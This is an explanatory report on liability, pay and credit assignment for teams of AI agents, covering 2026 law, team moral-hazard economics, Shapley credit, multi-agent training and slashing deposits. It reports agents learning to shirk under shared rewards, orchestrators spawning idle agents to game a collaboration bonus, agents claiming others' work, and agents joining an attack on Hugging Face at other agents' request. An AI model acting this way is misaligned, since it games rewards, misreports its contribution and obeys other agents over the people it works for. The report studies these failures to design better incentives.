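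List sees corporate liability as a model for filling responsibility gaps. A corporation can pay compensation even if no employee or director is individually liable. But he also asks how anyone would punish a group of AI agents, which, unlike a corporation, may have no assets for a court to take. The group would need money of its own, perhaps from a deposit.

Legal status could also shield the people behind the group from liability. If the weather company could register its team as a separate legal person with $5,000 in the bank, the building firms might recover only that amount. Franklin mentions that Argentina's government is considering legal recognition for companies run by AI. Such recognition would be safer for victims if it added to the owners' liability instead of replacing it.

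### The law at the end of 2026

*Governing AI Agents* lists liability across the chain of suppliers as one of five unresolved governance issues. Lawmakers have settled parts of this issue, but none of the main measures was designed for a team of agents.

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The weather company could not argue in its defence that the coder had acted alone. But the law does not make the company liable, so the building firms would still have to establish a claim, for example that the company broke its contract or was careless. The company could still dispute what caused the loss, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to the fault of others, such as a supplier that sent its technical notice with an invoice.

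The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the victim shows that it is likely. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

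The building firms would get nothing under the directive, though. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, lost personal data and damage to property, but does not let businesses claim for wasted hire charges. A crane operator injured in a storm might have a claim, but would have to show that the software was defective, because the directive does not count information, such as a wrong forecast, as a product.

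The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service under their own name, and to deployers, which use them. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must manage risks, document the design, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. An amendment in July 2026 postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

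The weather company assembled its own team, so it could be both provider and deployer. But a forecasting service for building firms probably falls outside the high-risk categories. Even where the duties apply, breaking them leads to fines from regulators, and the Act itself does not provide payments to victims. A breach could still help a victim prove a claim under other laws.

### Organisations without a leader

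American courts have already dealt with organisations that claimed to have nobody in charge. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, runs a blockchain project through votes by its token holders, often without directors or a registered company. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. According to the regulator, the founders had told users that handing control to a DAO would make the project "enforcement-proof".

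The regulator delivered the court papers through the DAO's help chat and online forum. A federal judge accepted this and let the case proceed against the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that acts for a common purpose without forming a company. In June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542. Nobody had appeared to defend it, so the case is a limited precedent. The two founders paid $250,000 in a separate settlement. The regulator treated them as personally liable because they had voted with their tokens on how to run the DAO.

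In 2024 another federal judge in California considered a claim by an investor who had lost money on tokens issued by Lido DAO. The judge ruled that the DAO could be a general partnership, a business that people run together for profit, with or without a formal agreement. The judge also ruled that three investment firms that had allegedly helped to govern the DAO could be partners, but dismissed the claim against a fourth firm because the investor had not alleged that it was involved enough. This early ruling decided only whether the claims could proceed, not whether they were true.

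The members in both cases were people and firms, not AI agents. But courts could apply the same reasoning to companies whose agents work together on an open network, especially if the companies share the revenue and vote on the rules. Each general partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a company that contributed one minor agent might have to pay for the whole loss.

### Who pays when one company cannot

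Suppose agents from three companies, A, B and C, jointly cause a $100,000 loss. A court puts 50% of the fault on A, 30% on B and 20% on C, but A is insolvent and can pay nothing. Under joint and several liability (joint liability for short), the victim can claim the whole loss from any liable company. Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share.

| | Joint liability | Proportionate liability |
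|---|---|---|
| A pays (50% at fault) | $0 | $0 |
| B pays (30% at fault) | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| C pays (20% at fault) | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Victim recovers | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Victim is left with | No loss | A loss of $50,000 |

The figures in the joint column hold if B and C divide A's share in the ratio of their own fault, 3:2. The victim can collect the full $100,000 from B before they do so, and B can then seek $40,000 from C.

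Joint liability is hard on C, which pays twice its share. If B also failed, C would pay $100,000 despite bearing only 20% of the fault. Proportionate liability avoids this but leaves the victim, who was not at fault, with half the loss. Some legal systems combine the two. California, for example, keeps joint liability for economic losses in injury cases but limits each defendant to its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

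The choice between proportionate and joint liability matters more when attribution is unreliable. Suppose one expert puts A's share of the fault at 30% and another puts it at 70%. Under proportionate liability, the victim recovers $70,000 if the court believes the first expert and $30,000 if it believes the second. Under joint liability, the victim recovers $100,000 either way, and the experts' disagreement affects only what B and C owe each other. Gabison and Xian note that courts turn to joint liability when they cannot separate the causes, which will often happen with teams of agents.

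The rules also affect how companies choose their partners. Under joint liability, C has a reason to check whether A has money or insurance before letting its agent work with A's. It has much less reason to check under proportionate liability, and a business could put its riskiest agent in a company with no assets, leaving victims to bear that company's share of the loss.

### Agents chosen while the work is under way

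A company can check another company's finances only if it knows that they will be working together. Srinivasan, writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers a case where one company's agent hands a task to a second company's agent, which then calls a third company's agent. No human chose this combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

Agents that hire other agents strain the rules on product liability first. Courts usually deal with components that a manufacturer selected before selling the product. If the weather company's treasurer agent hired a checking agent during a release, a court would have to decide whether the treasurer's developer had "assembled" a product from parts it never specified. The new EU directive makes a manufacturer liable for defective components that it added or allowed others to add. A developer that lets its agent hire any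 provider may have given that permission in advance, but courts have not settled this.

Srinivasan also argues that an employer's liability for its workers fails here, because nobody authorised the specific chain of agents. This seems too strong, since an employer can be liable for acts it never specifically authorised, as long as they fall within the worker's job. It is harder to decide whether any of the companies resembles an employer. Gabison and Xian explain that courts look at the contract and at how much control the principal had, and that a business is usually not vicariously liable for an independent contractor. An outside agent that the treasurer hires for a single check looks more like a contractor than the company's own reviewer does.

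A third problem is evidence, because the victim has to prove a claim from logs that the companies may not have kept. Srinivasan therefore proposes requiring logs at every handover and giving each agent an identity that can be traced to its developer. These measures would help under almost any liability rule. She also wants legislators to specify how companies share the loss, and suggests joint liability, proportionate liability or a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

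According to Srinivasan, AB 316 does not specify which of several companies loses the right to blame the AI. From its wording, all of them appear to, since it covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system. It leaves open how much each of them pays. Presuming that the orchestrating agent's developer is responsible would give victims an obvious company to sue, but this would be hard to apply to the weather team, which has no orchestrator.

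### What the companies can settle in advance

Reid and colleagues propose that organisations running agents ensure every agent has an identifiable party that answers for its actions, the work it does and the limits on its behaviour. They also propose that organisations decide in advance who will be accountable, for example the owner of a system or the person who approves its actions, so that accountability does not depend on finding one decisive agent afterwards. They do not address legal doctrine or make policy recommendations.

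At the weather company, one manager could answer for changes to suppliers' data and another for releases. The first would have to explain why the notice about the new units stopped at the treasurer, even if every agent had followed its instructions. This handles the problem of many hands better than searching for the guilty agent would. But the company would also have to give both managers enough time and authority to do the job. Otherwise they would become two more crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

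How far such arrangements reach depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings.

| Setting | Who can assign responsibility | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | Shared accounts can hide whom an agent was acting for |
| Several organisations follow agreed rules | The organisations together, through their agreement | Each company's logs stop at its own boundary |
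| Open network with no common authority | Each organisation, for its own agents only | Nobody can make the others identify themselves |

Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations that follow agreed rules set out liability, standards of conduct and how to handle disputes in their agreement. The organisations would also need a shared way to identify agents and a shared tamper-evident log, in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions.

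One of their examples shows why a dispute process matters. A buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer cannot cancel the deal on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check before the final commitment would have prevented the problem, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to withdraw.

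Agreements to split losses bind only the companies that sign them, and the victim is often an outsider. If A, B and C agree to split losses 50:30:20, that should not reduce what an outsider can claim from any one of them. The companies can therefore be jointly liable to victims and still divide the losses among themselves as agreed. The victim gets paid without waiting for the companies to settle who owes what, and each company still has a reason to keep good records, because it needs them to recover money from the others.

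In an open network there may be no agreement and no known company to sue. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Technical standards exist for verifying an agent's identity, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues advise treating unknown agents as potentially hostile and limiting what one's own agents can do with them. The weather company, for example, could forbid its treasurer to hire any provider whose owner it cannot identify, or at least require a deposit that could be used to pay the company's customers if the owner never came forward.

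## Paying each agent when the result is joint

Attribution and liability apply only after a failure. The weather company could also try to prevent failures by tying each agent's fee to how well the service does. Suppose each of the four agents has a different owner, who pays for its computing. An owner then saves money if its agent does less, for instance if the reviewer reads only part of the code. The company can see how well the service does, but not how much work each agent did.

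### Why sharing the output leads to too little work

In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström proved that a team cannot divide its output in a way that makes every member work as hard as would be best for the team, if pay depends only on the total. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a short version of the argument. Suppose output x depends on everyone's effort. Agent i puts in effort aᵢ at a cost of vᵢ(aᵢ) and receives a share sᵢ(x) of the output. The team's surplus, which is output minus everyone's costs, is largest when a little more effort from any agent would add exactly as much output as it costs:

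∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

But the agent compares that cost with the increase in its own pay, so it stops when

sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning that agent i receives all of any extra output. But if the shares always add up to the output, their slopes add up to 1, so two or more agents cannot each have a slope of 1.

Suppose the four agents' output equals their total effort, and effort a costs an agent a²/2. The marginal cost of effort is then a, and each unit of effort adds 1 to output, so the team does best when each agent's effort is 1. With equal shares, an agent keeps only a quarter of what it adds, so it stops at 1/4.

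| | Best for the team | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of each agent | 1 | 0.25 |
| Output | 4 | 1 |
| Total cost | 2 | 0.125 |
| Surplus | 2 | 0.875 |

Border warns that the short argument covers only pay that changes smoothly with output, and gives a longer proof for pay that can jump. The example illustrates the idea. If one agent cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9, it saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095. The company cannot tell which agent did it, so it has to cut everyone's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.38 in total, to deter all four. But output has fallen by only 0.1, so the shares cannot fall by a total of 0.38 and still add up to the output.

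### Paying nobody if the team misses its target

The theorem no longer applies if the team can leave some output undistributed. Suppose each agent receives 1 if output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects the others to work then gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by working too, and receives nothing if it does any less.

This scheme also has an equilibrium in which nobody works, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own effort. An agent that expects the others to do nothing would have to put in an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn 1. In other equilibria, only some agents work. If one agent does nothing, the other three can still reach the target with an effort of 4/3 each. That costs each of them about 0.89 and leaves a gain of 0.11, so they still work, and the idle agent also receives 1.

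The scheme is also harsh when output depends partly on luck. If the supplier's feed goes down for an hour and output comes to 3.9, four hard-working agents go unpaid.

The threat is also hard to carry out. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that once output has fallen short, all the members would rather cancel the contract and share what there is. They can prevent this by promising the output to an outsider, who will then insist on the contract, but the outsider then gains if the team fails. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, see this as a reason such schemes are less common than ordinary supervision, even though they would save the cost of supervising.

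In the example, the outsider gets nothing if output is 4 but gets 3.9 if output is 3.9, so it could gain by bribing the coder to cut its effort to 0.9. The coder would give up a gain of 0.5 and still bear a cost of 0.405, so any bribe above 0.905 is enough. The outsider could pay that and keep nearly 3. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, designed a way of paying the outsider that removes its reason to cheat. On an open network, a smart contract could destroy the unpaid money, so that nobody would profit from a missed target. Forfeited deposits raise the same question of who receives the money.

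Rasmusen's own solution is to keep all the output within the team and punish members at random. In what he calls a scapegoat contract, one randomly chosen member pays a penalty after a shortfall and the others share the proceeds. In a massacre contract, everyone pays except one randomly chosen member, who takes everything. Rasmusen proves that if any contract that shares out the whole output can produce the best effort, a massacre contract can. These contracts work only if the members dislike risk. Under a massacre contract with no penalty beyond lost pay, an agent that cuts its effort to 0.9 still receives 3.9/4 = 0.975 on average. It loses 0.025 and saves 0.095, so an agent that cares only about its average pay will cut its effort.

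A more practical remedy is to measure more than one result. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a team of n members can usually share out its whole output and still get the best effort if the number of separate measures is greater than the members' total number of choices divided by n − 1. Four agents with one choice each need more than 4/3 measures, so two would be enough, such as forecast accuracy and the hours the service was available. If each agent made three choices, the company would need five measures.

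### Fewer agents instead of smaller bonuses

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, considers what a company should do when it can measure the team's output only roughly. In his model, each agent gets a fixed payment plus a bonus b for every unit of measured team output. The agents dislike risk, so the company has to compensate them for the errors in the measurement. The best bonus is

b = q / (1 + r × c × G(n) × σ²),

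where q is the price of a unit of output, r is how strongly the agents dislike risk, c reflects the cost of their effort and σ² is the basic amount of noise in the measurement. G(n) describes how the noise grows with the number of agents, n.

Suppose output sells for $10 a unit, c is 1, G(n) is n² and r × σ² is 1/16. The best team then has four agents. The table shows what happens if σ² quadruples.

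| | Bonus per unit | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents, original noise | $5 | $100 |
| Four agents, four times the noise | $2 | $40 |
| Two agents, four times the noise | $5 | $50 |

The company does better by halving the team and keeping the bonus the same. Ray proves that the best bonus stays exactly the same only if the noise grows as a power of the number of agents, as it does here. Otherwise the bonus must also change, but by less than it would with a fixed team.

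The result is of little use to the weather company, which cannot drop its coder just because measurement has become harder. Ray assumes identical agents, so his model better fits a large group of interchangeable workers. Under his model, the company pays four bonuses of $5, or $20, for each unit that sells for $10, and recovers the difference by charging each agent a fixed $75. Once the agents have paid, the company would gain if output fell, as it would with the group target.

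Ray adds a supervisor that can spend resources to make the measurement more accurate. This supervisor gets a share of the team's output, unlike the reviewer in the earlier example, which earned a reward for reporting faults. It monitors the team to make its own pay steadier, so a risk-neutral supervisor would not monitor at all. Ray argues that machines may be risk-averse too, because a very low payoff could use up an agent's budget and force it to shut down. That could be true of an agent that pays for its own computing, but Ray's paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether any real agent behaves this way.

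### Difference rewards and Shapley shares

If the company can estimate what the service would have earned without a particular agent, it no longer has to rely on total earnings alone. Suppose it estimates monthly earnings for different combinations of its three technical agents.

| Agents at work | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Coder alone | $20,000 |
| Coder and reviewer | $40,000 |
| Coder and operations agent | $60,000 |
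| All three | $100,000 |
| Any combination without the coder | $0 |

A difference reward pays each agent the team's result minus the result without that agent. The coder gets $100,000 − $0 = $100,000, the reviewer $100,000 − $60,000 = $40,000 and the operations agent $100,000 − $40,000 = $60,000. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on what the agent does, so an agent that raises earnings by a dollar receives the whole dollar, as Holmström's condition requires. But the three rewards add up to $200,000, twice what the service earns.

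The total is too high because the agents need one another, so the same earnings are counted in several agents' rewards. If the output were the sum of their separate contributions, as in the example with a²/2, the rewards would add up to the output. The total would be too low if two agents did the same work. For example, two reviewers that always caught the same faults would each get nothing, because the service would do just as well with only one of them.

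The company could bring the total down to $100,000 by charging each agent a fixed fee of about $33,300. If it also sets the subtracted amounts in advance, a $10,000 fall in earnings costs each agent $10,000. The company then pays out $30,000 less and ends up $20,000 better off, which makes it the outsider that profits from failure.

Under the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, each agent's share is the increase in the team's earnings when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time. The shares always add up to exactly what the team earns.

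| Order of joining | Coder adds | Reviewer adds | Operations agent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, reviewer, operations | $20,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Coder, operations, reviewer | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Reviewer, coder, operations | $40,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Reviewer, operations, coder | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Operations, coder, reviewer | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Operations, reviewer, coder | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
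| Average (Shapley share) | $56,700 | $16,700 | $26,700 |

The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include agent i, |S| is the number of agents in the group and v(S) is what the group earns. It is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, agents that play the same part get the same share, and the shares from two separate tasks can be added together.

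These conditions concern fairness, and Holmström's theorem still applies. Suppose more careful reviewing would raise the full team's earnings by $12,000, to $112,000, without changing what any smaller group could earn. Each agent's Shapley share would rise by $4,000. If the extra care cost the reviewer's owner $5,000, the owner would not pay for it, even though the team would gain $7,000 after that cost. A difference reward would raise the reviewer's pay by the full $12,000.

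### Estimating shares from one run

Shapley shares need a value for every possible group of agents, and the number of groups roughly doubles with each new agent, from seven groups for three agents to 1,023 for ten. With language models, the company would have to run the team again for each group, and the remaining agents might do something different each time. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes a narrower rerun that estimates the value of one message by replacing it, letting the team continue from there and comparing the final results.

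*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that needs no reruns. A language model reads the record of one run, picks out the parts of the final answer that earned points, and traces each part back to the agents whose work it depended on. Those agents share the points. Suppose the treasurer passes on the supplier's notice, the coder writes the conversion from it, and the reviewer summarises the notice in a message that nobody uses. The treasurer and the coder would each get half the credit for the correct wind speed, and the reviewer would get none.

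In a test with three agents answering medical questions, this method used 85.7% fewer model calls than calculating the full Shapley shares. That is the expected saving when one run replaces seven, and it would be much greater with a larger team. The two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.814, meaning they put roughly nine in ten pairs of agents in the same order. The order of the agents' work didn't matter in this test, which is rarely true of a software team.

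The method can also undervalue a reviewer. A reviewer that reads every release and correctly approves it adds nothing traceable to the final product, so a company that paid it by this method could end up without a reviewer. Jiang and colleagues found cases of this kind, in which an agent contributed little content but did a lot of damage when it failed.

### A bonus for the best agent

The company might instead have two coders compete, and give a $1,000 bonus to whichever produces more. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017) shows that this can go badly if the agents have options the company doesn't know about. Suppose each coder can, without any effort, claim the other's work as its own. If the other coder is working, claiming its work wins the $1,000 for certain. If the other is also claiming, they tie and get $500 each, whereas a coder that kept working would get nothing.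 Both therefore claim, and the company pays $1,000 for no work.

Paying each agent a fixed share of the total removes this temptation, because taking a colleague's work doesn't raise the total. Dai and Toikka prove that fixed shares give the best guaranteed result when the company doesn't know everything the agents can do. Fixed shares still lead to too little effort, as Holmström showed, but they don't give agents a reason to harm one another. That seems a good trade-off for AI agents, because their designers often fail to foresee what the agents will try.

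Comparing agents can still provide useful information. If both coders are slow in the same week, the likely cause is the supplier's documentation, and the company shouldn't blame either of them. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981), an earlier version of his article, Holmström concluded that this information is the only benefit of relative pay and that competition in itself is worthless.

### Rewards during training

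Developers also use rewards to train models before deploying them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. These rewards are only numbers, so they don't have to add up to a fixed total. A developer can satisfy Holmström's condition by giving every agent the team's full score, without paying out any money.

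Agents trained on a shared reward can leave the work to others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists this among the recurring failures. An agent that did nothing useful gets the same credit for a success as the agent that did everything, so training does little to distinguish between them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair of agents trained to solve mathematical problems. One planned and the other was supposed to do the calculations. They measured how much an agent's message mattered by blocking the model from using it and checking how much the next step changed. Both agents mattered before training, but afterward the second agent often left its messages blank or repeated the plan, and the planner did nearly all the work.

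The pair solved 75.0% of a set of 500 problems before training and 74.4% after it. With an instruction not to give trivial replies, the trained pair solved 75.6%. These differences are three and six problems and could easily be chance, so the loss of influence is better evidence of laziness than the scores.

Zhang, Li and colleagues blame part of the problem on the training method, which divided the credit for each attempt by its number of turns. If two attempts both succeed, one in two turns and one in four, each turn in the shorter attempt gets twice the credit. Lazy attempts tend to be shorter, so those that succeeded were reinforced more strongly. The same division should penalise each turn of a short failed attempt more heavily, although the researchers claim that the bias favours those attempts too. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it.

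### Giving each agent its own credit

Several methods estimate each agent's contribution during training. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses difference rewards, so an agent gets no credit if the others would have done as well without it. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines the team's accuracy, a Shapley-style share and a score for using tools well. It reports average gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over other multi-agent methods, but these figures are for the whole method, so we can't tell from them how much the Shapley-style share contributed.

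*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared different rewards on the same task. Teams of four or eight small Qwen models searched a collection of documents for statements that contradicted each other, and each team submitted everything its members reported. The table shows precision (the share of reported contradictions that were real) and recall (the share of real contradictions the team found).

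| Reward in training | Precision, four agents | Recall, four agents | Precision, eight agents | Recall, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 6.2% | 33.9% | 13.0% |
| Each agent's own success | 12.2% | 5.5% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| The team's score | 15.3% | 8.3% | 16.0% | 13.7% |
| Mostly Shapley credit | 58.4% | 9.2% | 49.7% | 14.2% |

When rewarded for their own success or the team's, the agents reported many more contradictions that weren't there. According to He and colleagues, these rewards encourage doubtful claims, whereas Shapley credit penalizes the agent that made the wrong claim.

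The scoring rule probably caused some of the damage. The teams trained on their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and He and colleagues prove that adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. The untrained team of four scored 10.5%, so adding a claim with even a 6% chance of being right would raise its expected score, and a team that learned this rule well would become less precise.

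The overall benefit of Shapley credit also varied with team size. It raised the F1 score from 10.5% to 15.9% with four agents, but only from 19.5% to 20.1% with eight. Every version of the team still missed more than 85% of the contradictions. Shapley shares were also only part of the reward. A quarter of its weight was on the team's score, and agents passed some of their credit to other agents whose messages they had built on.

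### Comparing whole teams

Other researchers think separate credit is unnecessary. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective reward and lets them learn their own roles. It cites earlier work on the video game StarCraft, in which agents trained only on a team reward did as well as those trained with more elaborate methods.

*s³* (2026) has eight separate teams attempt the same problem and compares each team's score with the average. Every member of a team gets the same credit:

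credit = (team's score − average score) / standard deviation.

If two of the eight teams succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each member of a successful team, including a lazy reviewer, gets a credit of about 1.7, and each member of a failed team gets about −0.6. Over many problems, though, teams with careful reviewers should succeed more often, so careful reviewing should become more common. But if the reviewers in all eight teams are equally lazy, the comparison does nothing to discourage laziness.

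The experiment by He and colleagues supports separate credit, while the StarCraft results support team rewards. The difference may depend on how much of each agent's work shows up in the result. In the search for contradictions, any agent could add false claims to a shared list, and none of them could tell from a single score for the list which claims were wrong.

Developers sometimes add a bonus for working together, and agents can exploit that too. The survey of training methods describes orchestrators that started extra agents with nothing useful to do, just to earn a bonus for working in parallel. One developer reduced the problem by adding a reward for subtasks that the extra agents finished. According to *Avalon-M1*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also trained with a collaboration bonus and a penalty for taking too long.

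### What agents may learn about one another

Rewarding agents for their individual contribution could teach them to exaggerate it. Anderson predicts that they would claim credit for others' work and hide their own so that nobody could copy it, for example when several agents do research and can see each other's code changes. The logic is the same as for Dai and Toikka's competing coders. Shapley credit also calls for caution when a language model judges who contributed what, because an agent could learn to write messages that make its part look larger.

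Training can also make agents too willing to follow others, as OpenAI believes it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An agent that earns its reward by doing what an orchestrator asks may learn to do what any other agent asks. Anderson considers it an important open question how readily an agent will drop its own task for one a group assigns. He would be less worried if this training explained most of the behaviour than if agents had learned to cooperate as a general strategy for getting results.

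The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is limited, since relatively few of the agents that joined the attack gave an assignment as a reason. OpenAI could test the explanation by training two copies of a model, one with tasks from an orchestrator and one without, and then having a stranger ask each to abandon its work.

Some training methods avoid dividing credit for a joint result by rewarding a step that a program can check. He et al. trained teams on tasks in which each agent held facts that the others lacked. They kept mainly opening messages that included all of the agent's private facts, and trained the next version of the model on those. They compared each team with separate agents that used the same amount of computing, counting the separate agents as correct if any one of them was. One type of team scored 25 percentage points below the separate agents before training and 16 points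 above them after two rounds.

The researchers had built the tasks, so they knew which facts each agent had to pass on. The weather company could not have known that a notice about units would matter. But it could check whether the treasurer forwards every technical notice it receives, and reward the treasurer for doing so, whether or not the next release succeeds.

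## Slashing: how large a deposit must be, and who decides that it is lost

The weather company can refuse to pay for bad work, but then the agent's owner loses only the fee it hoped to earn. With a deposit, the owner can also lose money it already has. This puts pressure on the owner, who chooses the model and pays for its computing, even if the agent doesn't respond to penalties.

### From deposit to payout

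Suppose the company hires an outside coder on an open network and asks its owner for a deposit. There are six steps.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Deposit | The owner locks $20,000 in a smart contract that lists the offences |
| Work | The coder writes the wind speed conversion, and the company publishes it |
| Challenge period | For 30 days, anyone can accuse the coder and submit evidence, and the owner cannot withdraw the money |
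| Proof or ruling | The smart contract checks the evidence itself, or an evaluator decides |
| Forfeiture | The contract takes some or all of the deposit |
| Payout | The contract burns the forfeited money or pays it to somebody, and returns the rest to the owner |

Burning money means sending it to an address from which nobody can retrieve it.

Networks handle the time between accusation and forfeiture differently. On Tangle, where operators run services for other people, the owner of a service can propose a slash and the operator can dispute it by posting a further bond. Anyone can carry out the slash once it is due, unless an administrator cancels it. The extra bond discourages guilty operators from disputing every case, but it could also prevent an innocent operator with no money left from disputing a slash. SatLayer, a similar network, gives the operator time to respond and cancels any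 slash still unfinished a week after the deadline for resolving it. Without such a limit, an accuser could freeze an innocent depositor's money indefinitely.

### How large the deposit must be

Let g be what the owner would gain from misconduct, p the chance of losing the deposit after misconduct, and q the chance of losing it after honest work. With a deposit of S, a dishonest owner gains g − pS on average, while an honest one loses qS. Honesty is at least as profitable if

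g − pS ≤ −qS,

which rearranges to

S ≥ g / (p − q).

Suppose the coder's owner could gain $10,000 by cutting corners on a large job.

| Chance of forfeiture after misconduct (p) | Chance after honest work (q) | Deposit needed | Honest owner's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | $20,833 | $417 |
| 50% | 10% | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| 12% | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| 12% | 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 |

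The deposit must be very large when the evaluator can barely tell misconduct from honest work. If p is no higher than q, no deposit is large enough, because honest owners lose their deposits at least as often as dishonest ones.

Locking up the money is also expensive. At 10% interest a year, 30 days cost the owner about $170 on a deposit of $20,833 and $820 on one of $100,000. To cover both this interest and the average loss from wrongful forfeitures, an honest owner would need about $590 more per job with the smaller deposit and $2,820 more with the larger one. The company would probably pay this through higher fees, so it may do better to spend the money on checking. If $1,000 of extra testing per job raised p from 12% to 50%, honest owners would need about $2,230 less per job.

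Large deposits also exclude small owners, as Gitcoin's *Staking/Slashing* (2026) points out. An independent developer with $30,000 could take the job if the deposit were $20,833 but not if it were $100,000, however good the developer's coder was.

A fee held in escrow can replace some or all of the deposit. When the treasurer hires a provider to check the wind speed conversion for $500, the provider can save $200 by skipping the check, but loses the $500 if the evaluator rejects the result. With p at 50% and q at 2%, the provider must have only $200/0.48 = $417 at risk, so no deposit is needed. With p at 12%, the provider must have $2,000 at risk, which means a deposit of $1,500 on top of the fee.

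The company can also reduce the harm to honest owners by starting with milder penalties. Lido, which stakes its customers' money through outside operators, does this for poor performance. According to Lido's *Penalties*, an operator first loses its reward for a 28-day period and receives a strike, but one bad period does not immediately reduce its bond. This suits mistakes that do little damage, but it would be a poor deterrent to an owner that can make $10,000 from a single offence and then leave.

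### Faults that prove themselves

Slashing works best when the misconduct produces its own evidence. The computers that keep a blockchain have to agree on one history, and in many blockchains they do this by voting. Each voter, called a validator, deposits a stake, and a larger stake carries more votes. In a common design, a decision becomes final once validators with two thirds of the total stake have signed it.

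Suppose 300 validators have equal stakes, and two conflicting decisions both become final. At least 200 validators signed each decision, so at least 100 must have signed both. In general, the overlap is at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of the stake. The rules forbid signing both, so the two signatures from any such validator prove that it broke the rules. Anyone can submit them to the blockchain, and a program can check them without an evaluator.

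The signatures prove what a validator did, but not why. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of a technical guide to Ethereum, almost every slashing seems to have happened because an operator ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps to keep it online if one failed. The only exception it mentions is a validator that attacked part of the system for building blocks. So q is above zero even when the evidence is perfect, although an operator can bring it close to zero by running the validator on only one machine.

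Faults of omission are harder to prove, because a validator that refuses to pass on someone's transactions looks the same as one whose messages were lost. *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, an article from the blockchain investment firm a16z crypto, describes one remedy, in which the other validators agree to continue with a version of the ledger where the accused have lost their stakes. However, someone who joins later cannot check whether the accusation was true.

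Some faults by AI agents can be proved from the record alone in the same way. A reviewer might sign both an approval and a rejection of the same release, an orchestrator might sign subcontracts worth more than its budget, or a provider might miss a deadline recorded on the blockchain. The company can also write a fixed test of the converter into the contract. But this covers only faults that somebody anticipated, and nobody had anticipated the missing conversion.

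### When the culprit can leave first

Proof of guilt is useful only if the deposit is still there when the proof arrives. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) identifies when a blockchain open to anyone can be guaranteed to make an attack costly for the attacker without harming honest participants. It finds two settings where no design can guarantee this and one where slashing can.

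In the first setting, messages arrive reliably, but honest validators may go offline at any time and the blockchain has to keep working without them. Suppose two groups each hold half the stake. One secretly approves its own history while ignoring the other group, then publishes it. A newcomer cannot tell which group was honest, because either might have lost contact with the other. Any rule that punished the attackers would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed. Slashing therefore offers no guarantee against an attacker with half or more of the stake.

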